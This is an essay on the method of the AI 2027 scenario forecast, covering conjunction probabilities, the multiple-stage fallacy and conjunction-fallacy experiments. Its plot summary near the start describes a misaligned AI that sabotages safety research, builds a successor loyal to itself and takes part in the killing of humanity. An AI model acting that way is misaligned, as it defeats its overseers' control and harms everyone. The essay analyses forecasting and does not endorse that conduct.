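# Methodological objections to month-by-month AI scenario forecasting

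## What a month-by-month AI scenario is and how AI 2027 was written

A scenario forecast is a dated story of the future that its writers offer as their best guess at what will happen. Unlike science fiction, it is meant to be accurate. An ordinary forecast gives the probability of a single event, such as an election result, while a scenario links dozens of events, each with a date and a cause. A widely read example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit research group, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy organisation; Romeo Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviewed Kokotajlo for jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, distinguishes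 people who dispute the predictions in *AI 2027* from those who doubt that a scenario is a sound way to forecast at all.

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, which can order a burrito but fail at many other tasks. An invented American company, OpenBrain, builds enormous datacentres and uses its models for AI research. By early 2026 its Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than it otherwise would, and by the end of that year the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil. In February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. A month later OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a superhuman coder. Agent-4, which follows in September, is better at AI research than any human, but it is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its makers tried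 to give it. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging safety work, someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a joint committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, as the AI Futures Project tells it, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4. Superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027. In 2030, once robots can run the economy without people, the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the company moves to a safer way of building AI, and its later systems turn out to be aligned, though nobody has had time to confirm this.

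AI 2027 covers the rest of 2025 in two chapters and 2026 in three, then gives each month of 2027 its own chapter and continues the race ending year by year to 2030. It dates four milestones in 2027: the superhuman coder in March, an AI with the same superiority across all AI research tasks in August, one vastly better than the best human researcher in November, and superintelligence in December. A panel beside the text shows figures that change as the reader scrolls, including, for late 2026, OpenBrain's annual revenue ($35 billion) and the peak power draw of the world's AI (38 gigawatts). In a box just before January 2027, the authors call their forecast up to that point "substantially more grounded than what follows". For 2025 and 2026 they could mostly extend straight lines through past growth in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research in the story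 and progress departs from those trends. The monthly chapters therefore begin where the authors' confidence drops. They suit the story, because more happens in each month once research accelerates, but they also mean that the most precise dates rest on the weakest evidence.

### How the authors made it

Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he wrote a first draft early in 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and Dean worked part-time on computing power and security. Kokotajlo dates the draft that became the published text to December 2024. He told Sun that the work took five people more than half a year full-time, but later in the same conversation said it took a whole year.

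The *AI 2027* team wrote the scenario in chronological order, one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. Kokotajlo said that when they came to the wilder parts of 2027, they would stop and play war games before writing more. In the current version of the game, described on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out events from April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staffers and journalists. The introduction to *AI 2027* puts the number of these exercises at about 25, while the *About Us* page gives more than a dozen in one place and over 30 in another.

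The games start in April 2027, which the group describes as the last moment in the scenario that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction", because major governments will consider extreme moves after it. The results of the games support this, since they differ each time. Most end with superintelligence, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. The team considered using the events of one game as the plot, but decided against it and borrowed ideas from several. The politics of the story from spring 2027 onward are therefore the team's own judgement, made after watching other people improvise many different outcomes.

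They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. Then they went back to the committee's decision and wrote the other branch, asking what would most likely have to happen for humans to stay in control. They recommend neither course. The group has published its advice separately, including a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July.

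More than 100 people commented on the draft at the end of December 2024, in the largest round of outside review. Some worked at Washington think tanks or in Congress. The reviewers the group thanks by name include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry's claims. Review on this scale probably removed many factual errors, but it is weaker evidence for the forecast as a whole, because a reviewer can correct a paragraph about chip exports without finding the scenario's ending plausible.

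Alongside the story, the authors published supplements, which are research papers on single questions. The timelines forecast estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, and the takeoff forecast covers the period between the automation of coding and superintelligence. Others deal with computing power, security and the goals that AIs might acquire. According to Lifland's account to AXRP, the story was only partly based on this research. The compute forecast came early, and the authors used its numbers in the story. For the AIs' goals, they listed several hypotheses and put the one they thought likeliest into the plot. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the arrival of superhuman AI to 2028 or 2029 would have required extensive rewriting. The authors therefore changed little, and those two supplements served mainly to explain their reasoning, though the takeoff work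 did help to space the milestones. The overall timing came from Kokotajlo, whose median date was close to the scenario's when the writing began and had moved later by the time of publication.

In the last stage, Alexander, who had volunteered part-time since October 2024, rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging. His co-authors say that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". Kokotajlo says that the rewriting did not change the content and that the events remained the team's best guess. If he is right, the vividness of *AI 2027* is no evidence of how likely the scenario is, because a professional writer added it after the forecasting was finished.

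### Where the form came from

Kokotajlo had worked at AI Impacts, a small think tank that tries to forecast the future of AI, and in June 2021 he and Katja Grace ran a two-day online event there. Kokotajlo (2021) described the plan in *Vignettes workshop*. Participants would write plausible future histories, or vignettes, read one another's, criticize the implausible parts ("Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?"), revise and repeat. He and Grace credited the idea to a colleague, John Salvatier. In *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), AI Impacts wrote that it wanted to check that abstract views about AI could take a believable concrete form, and to gather many such stories to "decrease bias in thinking about the future". It also said that it had no systematic method for choosing an unbiased selection. The project treated each vignette as one of a collection, and nobody had to defend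 any of them as the most likely.

Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that some participants invented a character and described a day in that person's life in 2035. He instead wrote a dated timeline that began in the present. In August 2021 he published an expanded version, *What 2026 looks like*, in which he explained his procedure. He wrote a history of 2022, conditioned on it (treated it as having happened and asked what would follow), wrote a history of 2023, and repeated the process. Each year in the essay therefore depends on all the years before it, including the details he invented for them.

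In the Effective Altruism Forum version of *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he had to "make a bunch of stuff up" to reach the level of detail he wanted, and that he expected the real world to diverge quickly from his account. He told future critics to produce something equally detailed that they had written in 2021 before holding the divergence against him. He later said in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that events had turned out closer to the essay than he had expected. That record earned *AI 2027* much of its early credibility.

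Kokotajlo had meant to carry the story past 2026. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the 2021 essay and that the job limited what he could say in public. *AI 2027* is the promised sequel. It follows the 2021 procedure but covers the crucial period month by month instead of year by year, and it adds a team, the games and the supplements.

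### Stories, probabilities and dates

The phrase "Daniel's median future" in the 2021 essay's forum title conflates a median with a story, a distinction the later debate depends on. A median requires values that can be put in order, such as dates, so a story can't have one. The table shows an invented forecaster's beliefs about when some event, such as the first superhuman coder, will happen.

| Year | Probability that it happens in that period | Probability that it has happened by the end of it |
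|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 10% | 62% |
| 2031–2035 | 18% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | |

The modal year is the year with the highest probability, here 2027. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened, which is late 2029 in the table. Percentiles extend this idea to other probabilities, so the 25th percentile is the end of 2027 and the 80th is the end of 2035. The same forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving odds of three to one that the event will come after 2027. The mode is earlier than the median because the possible dates extend much further after 2027 than before it.

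Alexander suggested that readers might think of *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one that moves faster than about 80% of the possibilities. If the possibilities are ordered by date instead, from earliest to latest, the same scenario is near the 20th percentile.

Here, a probability applies to a statement, such as the 40% in the table for "by the end of 2028". A story set in 2027 is one detailed way the 2027 row could come true, so its probability can be at most a share of that row's 20%. AI 2027 added a note in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been its modal year at publication and that its medians were somewhat later.

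### What the authors were aiming at

*AI 2027* says near the top, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." A few lines earlier, it says that it is as concrete as possible "even though this means depicting one of many possible futures". Lifland's interview suggests how the team pursued both aims. On the large questions, which for him were the timeline, whether the AIs are misaligned and how involved governments get, they tried to write down what they thought most likely. For smaller details, they chose something specific because the story needed it. For example, J. D. Vance wins the 2028 presidential election in the scenario, and Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the team was "super uncertain" and had used the best guess available.

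This is a reasonable division of labour, but it is not visible in the running narrative. Forecast and filler are both written in the same flat present tense, and a reader has to open the boxes and notes to tell them apart. The two stated aims also make the scenario hard to criticise. Anyone who attacks a detail will be told that this is only one of many futures, while readers impressed by the details have been assured that the authors were trying to be accurate.

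Critics of the method object that a long chain of details is improbable as a whole, even if each detail is plausible. They also argue that vivid narration and exact figures imply more knowledge than the authors had, and that labelling one path 2027 misleads the public when the authors' own median dates were later. The authors reply that writing a concrete story exposes assumptions that a probability alone leaves unstated, and that dated claims let other people check years later who was right.

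## Why each added detail makes a scenario less probable

The objection to long chains of details rests on an undisputed rule of probability. A conjunction, a claim that several things all happen, can never be more probable than any one of them. P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because every future in which both A and B happen is also a future in which A happens. The two sides are equal only when A makes B certain. AI 2027's second milestone, an AI superior to the best humans across all AI research tasks, already includes superior coding, so mentioning its coding ability does not make the forecast less probable, but almost every other added detail does.

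The chain rule shows how much each added detail lowers a scenario's probability. For three events, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), where P(B given A) is the probability of B in futures where A has happened. Using invented numbers for the scenario's committee vote, suppose there is a 10% chance that such a committee meets in late 2027, a 60% chance that it then votes to keep using the AI, and a 25% chance that a vote to continue splits 6–4. The meeting then has a probability of 10%, the decision to continue 6%, and the 6–4 decision 1.5%. Specifying the exact count cuts the probability by three-quarters, although nothing later in the plot depends on it.

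### Marcus's calculation

Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, applied this rule to the story. He complained that the team had shown no decision tree with a probability on each branch, and he thought a serious analysis would have estimated the chance of each "longshot" in the plot. His longshots included making AI systems reliable, the invention of "neuralese recurrence" (a way for an AI to reason in its own internal numbers instead of in written text), several specific political choices, the motives of future machines, and humanity being defeated without a fight. The scenario also reminded him of the Linda experiment, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than one of its own parts.

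Marcus then multiplied the probabilities himself. He supposed that the story had eight critical conditions and gave each a 1 in 20 chance, which he called generous. For simplicity, he assumed they were statistically independent, meaning that one coming true would not change the chances of the others. The product is about 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹, or 4 in 100 billion. The race ending closes with tame, human-like creatures in place of people, and Marcus called the chance of that within a decade "indistinguishable from zero".

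He didn't name the eight conditions or say where the 5% came from, and the result depends almost entirely on that figure. The table repeats the calculation with other values. Its last column shows the effect of splitting each step in two and giving each half the original step's probability.

| Probability of each step | Eight steps | Sixteen steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 in 100 billion | 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
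| 50% | 0.4% | 0.0015% |
| 80% | 17% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% |

Raising the probability of each step from 5% to 50% multiplies the probability of all eight by 100 million. Marcus did give reasons for pessimism, noting that companies promised in 2012 that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017, and in 2023 that language models would stop inventing facts within months. Those missed promises are a fair reason to doubt that any given advance will arrive on schedule, but they hardly justify 95% doubt about each of the eight. By his own reading of the timelines forecast, one of its three forecasters was 50% confident of a superhuman coder by 2027. That forecaster may have been badly wrong, and the other two were less confident, but Marcus called his calculation generous and should have explained why he started at a tenth of that figure.

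### Steps that depend on one another

The assumption of independence is an even bigger problem than the 5%. In a causal story, earlier events are supposed to cause later ones. Agent-1 speeds up the research that produces Agent-2, China steals Agent-2 because it is valuable, and the theft intensifies the race. If the causes work as described, each step raises the probability of the next.

Steps can also be linked without one causing another, because an early success is evidence about how fast AI research is moving. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that research is on a fast course, where each of eight steps has a 90% probability of happening on time, and an 80% chance that it is on a slow course, where each has a 5% probability. Before anything has happened, the forecaster should give each step a probability of 22%. Multiplying eight of those together gives about 5 in a million. The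 correct probability of all eight steps happening on time is 8.6% (20% of 43%, plus a negligible contribution from the slow course), which is about 16,000 times higher.

The chain rule gives the right answer in this example because the conditional probabilities rise. The first step has a probability of 22%. Given the steps before it, the second has a probability of 75%, the third 89%, and each of the rest about 90%, since every success makes the fast course more credible. The forecaster still thinks the whole sequence is unlikely, but nearly all of the doubt is about the first two steps. A sceptic who accepts this should put most of the effort into examining the early claims of a story like AI 2027.

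The scenario's takeoff forecast estimated that reaching superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research without help from AI, but about one year with it. According to the AI Futures Project, Steve Newman objected that this is a bet against Amdahl's law, which holds that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed-up of the whole. He put the acceleration at 250-fold, which would require that no more than 0.4% of the original work remain at human pace. One larger bottleneck would be enough to make the forecast wrong, so the single step "AI accelerates research" depends on many separate claims all being true.

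Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose answer the project endorsed, pointed out that the forecast assumes an AI better than the best human at all of AI research. He argued that such an AI could do whatever a human would have done, so hard-to-automate tasks would no longer be separate obstacles. He granted that a shortage of computing power for experiments might be very important. His reply therefore removes all but one of the conditions in Newman's conjunction. The remaining dispute is whether better ideas can make up for limited computing power, which is a much clearer question than whether a 250-fold speed-up sounds plausible.

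### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, or at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, while Silver's method implied 25% for the two remaining stages. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, has an entry on the *multiple stage fallacy* that includes this example.

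According to the entry, Silver's low starting figure may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people, but the error was in the last two factors, which Silver should have estimated as if Trump had already won the first four stages. With 75% for those two together and Silver's 50% for each of the others, the total would have been nearly 5% instead of under 2%. Even this comparison is a little unfair to Silver, because traders in March knew how large Trump's wins had been and who had dropped out, whereas a forecaster in August could only imagine that he had somehow survived.

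The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy and listed three causes. First, forecasters multiply unconditional probabilities when they should use conditional ones, and even those who try to use conditional ones revise their beliefs too little when they imagine a surprising stage having happened. Second, they overlook other routes to the same stage. Third, they lean towards middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look impossible, and a motivated sceptic has a reason to keep listing. Readers who have learned to fear overconfidence are especially vulnerable because they hesitate to assign 95% even where it is right. Yudkowsky advised giving up the method altogether, calling it "a doomed methodology".

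He cited, as an egregious example, a post by Jeff Kaufman on cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (writing as jefftk, 2016) replied that every probability in his post had been conditional on the earlier steps, as a footnote there explained. He saw one main route to revival and thought the alternatives too unlikely to matter. He had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the total had exceeded a threshold he had set beforehand, so he was not a motivated sceptic. He accepted that it is hard to imagine being surprised, and that this is a reason to trust such estimates less. He also admitted that his first version had so many categories of "other" failure that together they came to 75%.

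He defended the method in general by saying that it makes a forecaster think through the steps and so guards against the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take. As evidence he offered the conversion funnel, in which a business estimates how many people will complete each step towards, for instance, a purchase. He said that estimates made this way are more accurate than a single estimate of the overall rate. This supports the arithmetic more than it supports Marcus's use of it, because a business can observe thousands of customers at each step, whereas nobody has watched even one company build a superhuman coder.

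In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, an entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the probability that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less by 2043. They named ten steps and gave each a probability conditional on the ones before, from 16% for running costs below $25 an hour to 95% for no severe depression preventing this. The product is 0.4%. They warned readers that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated" to give low odds. Ten steps must average 79% for the product to reach even 10%.

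They checked their own list for the errors that Yudkowsky described, asking whether they had missed parallel paths and whether their figures were truly conditional. Conditioning raised some of their estimates and lowered others. They thought that in a world on its way to such an AI, companies would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today. They also expected governments to regulate more and wars to become more likely, because other countries would see their standing collapse. So links between a story's steps don't always make the story more probable. In AI 2027, too, success at one stage alarms the US and Chinese governments at the next.

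Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list of steps can't simply be applied to AI 2027. It includes cheap robots at scale, which they gave a 60% probability, because their definition of transformative AGI covers physical work. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives before robots can run the economy. The necessary steps depend on the outcome, so a critic who multiplies probabilities has to specify which outcome they mean. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did, and readers can replace any factor they dispute, which they can't do with Marcus's eight unnamed steps. Because disputed factors can be replaced, Yudkowsky's blanket rejection of such calculations also goes too far. If the factors are right, adding steps doesn't lower the result, since splitting a 90% step into two of about 95% each leaves the product about the same.

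### When one step comes late

Marcus also made an argument about delay that doesn't involve multiplying probabilities. He wrote that if "great" AI research agents did not exist by the end of 2025, everything else in the essay would move back, and that a delay to any later longshot would have the same effect. He concluded that AI 2027 almost certainly underestimates the time left to prepare for general intelligence, "by years if not decades". He added that the whole scenario fails if any single step doesn't happen. That is a different claim, because a step that never happens can rule out the ending, while a late step only postpones it.

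The claim about delay holds for steps that follow one another, as Agent-3 follows Agent-2, but not for events outside that sequence. China could steal the weights in May 2027 instead of February without delaying OpenBrain's superhuman coder, although the politics would change. Some lost time may also be recovered, because builders go on adding datacentres while researchers struggle with an unreliable agent, so the next stage can start with more computing power than in the scenario. And a single three-month slip moves the later dates by about three months. Marcus's estimate of decades must therefore rest on his separate doubt that anyone will soon solve the hardest technical problems, which may well be justified but doesn't follow from the order of the steps.

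In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, Max Harms calls the AI 2027 scenario "unrealistically smooth". He lists shocks that might happen within thirty months, such as tariffs on AI chips, a terrorist attack, a war or sweeping regulation. Some surprises would speed AI up, he writes, but not by as much as others could slow it down.

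AI 2027's reply to a reader who had written a slower alternative agrees with part of this. It supposes a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. The plot includes none of them because each is less likely than not to happen, but at least one of them probably will. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. The reply gives this as one reason why the median date was later than the modal year. Leaving out the crash, the war and the unrest is also a claim about what will happen, as much a step in the scenario as the theft of Agent-2, and a reader who multiplies only the probabilities of the events on the page will miss it.

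### The exact story and the futures that resemble it

When Sun asked Kokotajlo whether stacking up claims led into very low-probability territory, he told jasmi.news that each added claim makes the whole less likely, and that the probability of "literally this scenario happening is extremely small". He still called it the team's genuine best guess. These statements are consistent if "best guess" compares the scenario only with others of the same length. Kokotajlo used that standard in 2021, when he wrote in *What 2026 looks like* that he knew of no alternative that was similarly detailed and clearly more plausible to him. A scenario can meet that standard even if its probability is one in a billion, as long as the alternatives are no more probable.

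He then defended a looser claim, that there will be many broad similarities between the scenario and what happens. This claim covers every future that shares certain features with the story, for example that AI automates AI research within a few years and then escapes its makers' control. Those futures include AI 2027 with every detail in place, along with every variant in which the theft happens in May, or never, or the committee splits 7–3. The probability of the looser claim is the sum of the probabilities of all these futures, so it can be substantial even when each of them has a probability close to zero.

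Kokotajlo's 2021 essay has already failed as a literal sequence. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, notes that American chip restrictions came in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, that an AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025, and that a predicted wave of AI propaganda did not appear. He still found the essay "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since, but he was judging the work of a colleague and co-author, and he already knew which parts had come true. Kokotajlo's phrase about broad similarities also leaves room for generous judgment after the fact, because he didn't say which similarities would count and could later widen the criteria to fit almost any outcome.

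In the story, the AIs come to want things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power or resources, for their own sake. Lifland recalled to AXRP that the team gave that particular goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, but he thinks the ending does not depend on it. Once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, he thinks the disaster is "overdetermined" and the biological weapon is just one means that the writers picked.

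The arithmetic behind such a view is the reverse of Marcus's. If five independent routes lead to an outcome and each has a probability of 10%, the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. An outcome can thus be fairly likely even though every particular account of how it comes about is improbable. The total changes if the routes are not independent. It is 50% if no two of them can happen together, but only 10% if all five rely on one doubtful assumption, so that they open or close together. The links between events that raise the probability of a chain of steps above Marcus's tiny number therefore also weaken an argument from many routes, and a defender of AI 2027 who uses both arguments has to distinguish links between the steps of one route from links between routes.

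Long lists of routes to an outcome can mislead just as long lists of steps can. The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, by the user TFD, describes the reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy. Someone who names many separate ways for a thing to happen, and slightly overestimates each, will end up with a large total. Ten mutually exclusive routes at 3% each add up to 30%, while the same ten at 6% add up to 60%, and few readers would dispute either figure for a single route. TFD adds that people rarely do this sum openly. They just say that the case is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, and the overestimate goes unstated. Calling an outcome "overdetermined" is a similar claim, which may be correct but can't be checked until someone lists the routes and gives each a probability.

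Most of the team's war games end in superintelligence, but they assume that the superhuman coder arrives, so they can't show how probable the whole path is.

A class of futures is usually a conjunction too, but of far fewer claims. The invented forecaster in the earlier table gave a 20% chance to a superhuman coder first arriving in 2027. Suppose this person also thinks superintelligence would follow within a year half the time, and that it would be misaligned in 60% of those cases. The outline of the race ending, without details such as the votes and memos, then has a probability of 6%. If the outline allows the coder to arrive at any time up to the end of 2030, which the same forecaster gave a 62% chance, its probability rises to about 19%. Marcus's objection is decisive against the literal text, as Kokotajlo agrees. It counts against the outline only through the three probabilities multiplied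 together, so someone who rejects the outline has to say which of them is too high.

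## Why detailed stories seem more likely than they are

Each added detail makes a forecast less probable, but it can make people believe the forecast more. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of its parts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), after putting dozens of problems to more than 3,000 people. Marcus cited the best known of these, the Linda experiment, in criticizing AI 2027, but their experiments on forecasts of world events are closer to what readers of AI 2027 do.

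### The Linda problem

Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. After reading this description, 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia chose the more probable of two statements, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement can't be more probable, yet 85% chose it.

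Tversky and Kahneman explained this by representativeness, which is how well a description matches one's picture of a person or thing. The longer statement sounds more like Linda. When they left out the sketch and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the rule. In other versions, subjects ranked the two statements along with six others. In those versions, 88% ranked the combination above its less likely part, and doctoral students in decision science did no better than undergraduates who had never studied statistics.

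Knowledge of the subject matter didn't help either. The researchers asked 103 practising internists how likely various symptoms were in a patient with a blood clot in the lung or another described condition. On average, 91% ranked a typical symptom combined with a very untypical one as more likely than the untypical one alone. Training in statistics did help when people could compare the two options directly. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake when they rated the likelihood of the bank teller and the feminist bank teller on a scale.

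### Earthquakes, floods and a break with Moscow

The Linda problem is about the present, but planners often rely on scenarios of the future, so Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people make the same mistake when forecasting. In April 1982 they asked 245 students to estimate the probability of various events in 1983, on a nine-step scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Half of the students judged an outcome alone, and the other half judged the same outcome together with a possible cause.

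That July they repeated the exercise with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. The table gives the average estimates as geometric means, which keep one very high guess from dominating the result.

| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% | 1.4 |
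| Forecasters | The USA and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% | 3.4 |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% | 1.6 |

In all three cases, the people who read the longer statement gave the higher probability. Each person saw only one version of a question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Readers of AI 2027 are in the same position, since they read the detailed account without the bare claim beside it.

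The differences are statistically significant, but they concern very small probabilities. Adding a Russian invasion of Poland to the forecast raised the average estimate by a third of a percentage point. The same 3.4-fold increase is impossible for an event that people already think 40% likely, and the experiment doesn't show how much adding a cause would raise that estimate. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that they had designed their problems to bring out the error, so their results don't measure how common it is.

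### How a cause makes an outcome seem likely

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation begins with availability, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked students how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and the median guess was 13.4. Other students, asked about seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place, guessed 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in that place. It is easier to think of words by their endings. In the same way, a reader may struggle to imagine what would make Washington and Moscow break off relations until a forecast mentions an invasion of Poland.

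Tversky and Kahneman added a second step to their explanation for scenarios in which one event causes another. People find it more natural to ask how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely both are to happen. For example, a diplomatic break would be fairly likely if Russia invaded Poland. The two psychologists proposed that people use this higher probability as a starting point, or anchor, which pulls up their estimate of both events happening.

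To test whether the link itself mattered, they asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Of these, 58% wrongly chose the second. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, the error rate fell to 29%. Both versions combined the same two facts, but only the first let readers see the man's age as an explanation for his heart attack.

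Adding a motive can also make an act seem more likely. Students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. They ranked "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" as more likely, on average, than other students ranked "killed one of his employees". Tversky and Kahneman found that a cause or motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act when it explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't immediately come to mind. China's theft of Agent-2 in AI 2027 fits this description. It explains why the American government accepts more risk, many readers will find it believable, and few would have thought of it unprompted.

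A reader of AI 2027 makes this kind of judgement at every step. If OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any human, it is quite believable that research speeds up, and if research speeds up, that a better AI follows. These judgements may all be right, but it is a mistake to judge how likely the whole sequence is by how believable each step seems given the one before.

In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman set out a general model of such mistakes, which he called attribute substitution. Someone who faces a hard question answers an easier one without noticing. Here, people judge how coherent a story about the future is instead of how probable that future is.

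Other psychologists tested the effect of imagination more directly. Before the American presidential election of 1976, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought its own candidate's victory more likely than the other group did, although imagining a result gave them no new information about it. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues had students imagine catching an invented disease. Students who pictured familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought themselves more likely to catch it, while those who tried to picture obscure symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought themselves less likely to.

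The disease experiment complicates the objection that detail makes AI 2027 seem more likely than it is. If events seem more likely when they are easy to imagine, they should seem less likely when they are hard to imagine, as parts of the scenario are. Most people can picture an AI agent ordering a burrito, but far fewer can picture hundreds of thousands of AIs doing a year's research in a few weeks. Readers who can't may find that chapter less believable because of its detail.

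### What the subjects took the question to mean

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer became the best-known critic of these experiments. He argued that "probable" has several ordinary meanings, including "plausible", and that a subject who reads it that way is not wrong to choose the feminist bank teller. He also held that the rules of probability apply to frequencies in a group, so they do not clearly apply to a single case like Linda's. In his view, a fair test would ask how many of 100 women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers. Gigerenzer and his colleague Ralph Hertwig claimed that most of the errors then disappear.

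Tversky and Kahneman had already found much the same thing in 1983. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the combination. The error rate fell to 25% when they asked how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11% when students also estimated the number of men over 55. In their view, thinking about individual cases helps people see that one group is contained in another. Both sides therefore agreed that counting reduces the error, but they disagreed about what the remaining errors meant.

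They had also run an experiment that didn't use the word "probable". Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up within 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The options included RGRRR and GRGRRR, which is the same sequence with a green added at the front. Anyone who rolls the longer sequence has also rolled the shorter one, yet 65% of the students who played for real money bet on the longer one. It has a higher share of green, so it looks more like the die. Gigerenzer's point about the meanings of "probable" can't explain those bets.

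*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports an "adversarial collaboration", a test that Hertwig and Kahneman agreed on, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig argued that counting removes the error and that some earlier subjects had read "bank tellers and feminists" as the two groups added together, as in "I invited friends and colleagues". He proposed the phrases "and are" and "who are" to remove the ambiguity. With counting alone, the error persisted for all the phrases. When the experimenters also removed the unrelated statements around the critical ones, it disappeared with Hertwig's wording. He and Kahneman still interpreted the results differently.

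Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar et al., 2021) repeated the experiment in a preregistered study of 1,032 people. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry on *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* The description of Linda produced the error again, and the study found no evidence that ambiguous wording caused it. The description of a second character, James, did not produce the error. The effect is therefore real but depends on the description, so it is not safe to assume that every detailed text will produce it.

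The forecasting experiments asked for estimates as percentages on a scale, which leaves less room for reading "probable" as "plausible". The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* on the forum LessWrong adds that because each group of forecasters saw only one statement, nobody can have taken "suspension" to mean suspension without an invasion. Hertwig's point about "and" could in principle apply to the Polish question, since an invasion or a suspension is more likely than a suspension. It can't apply to the students' question, in which the earthquake is "causing" the flood. That question also produced the smallest ratio of the three, 1.4.

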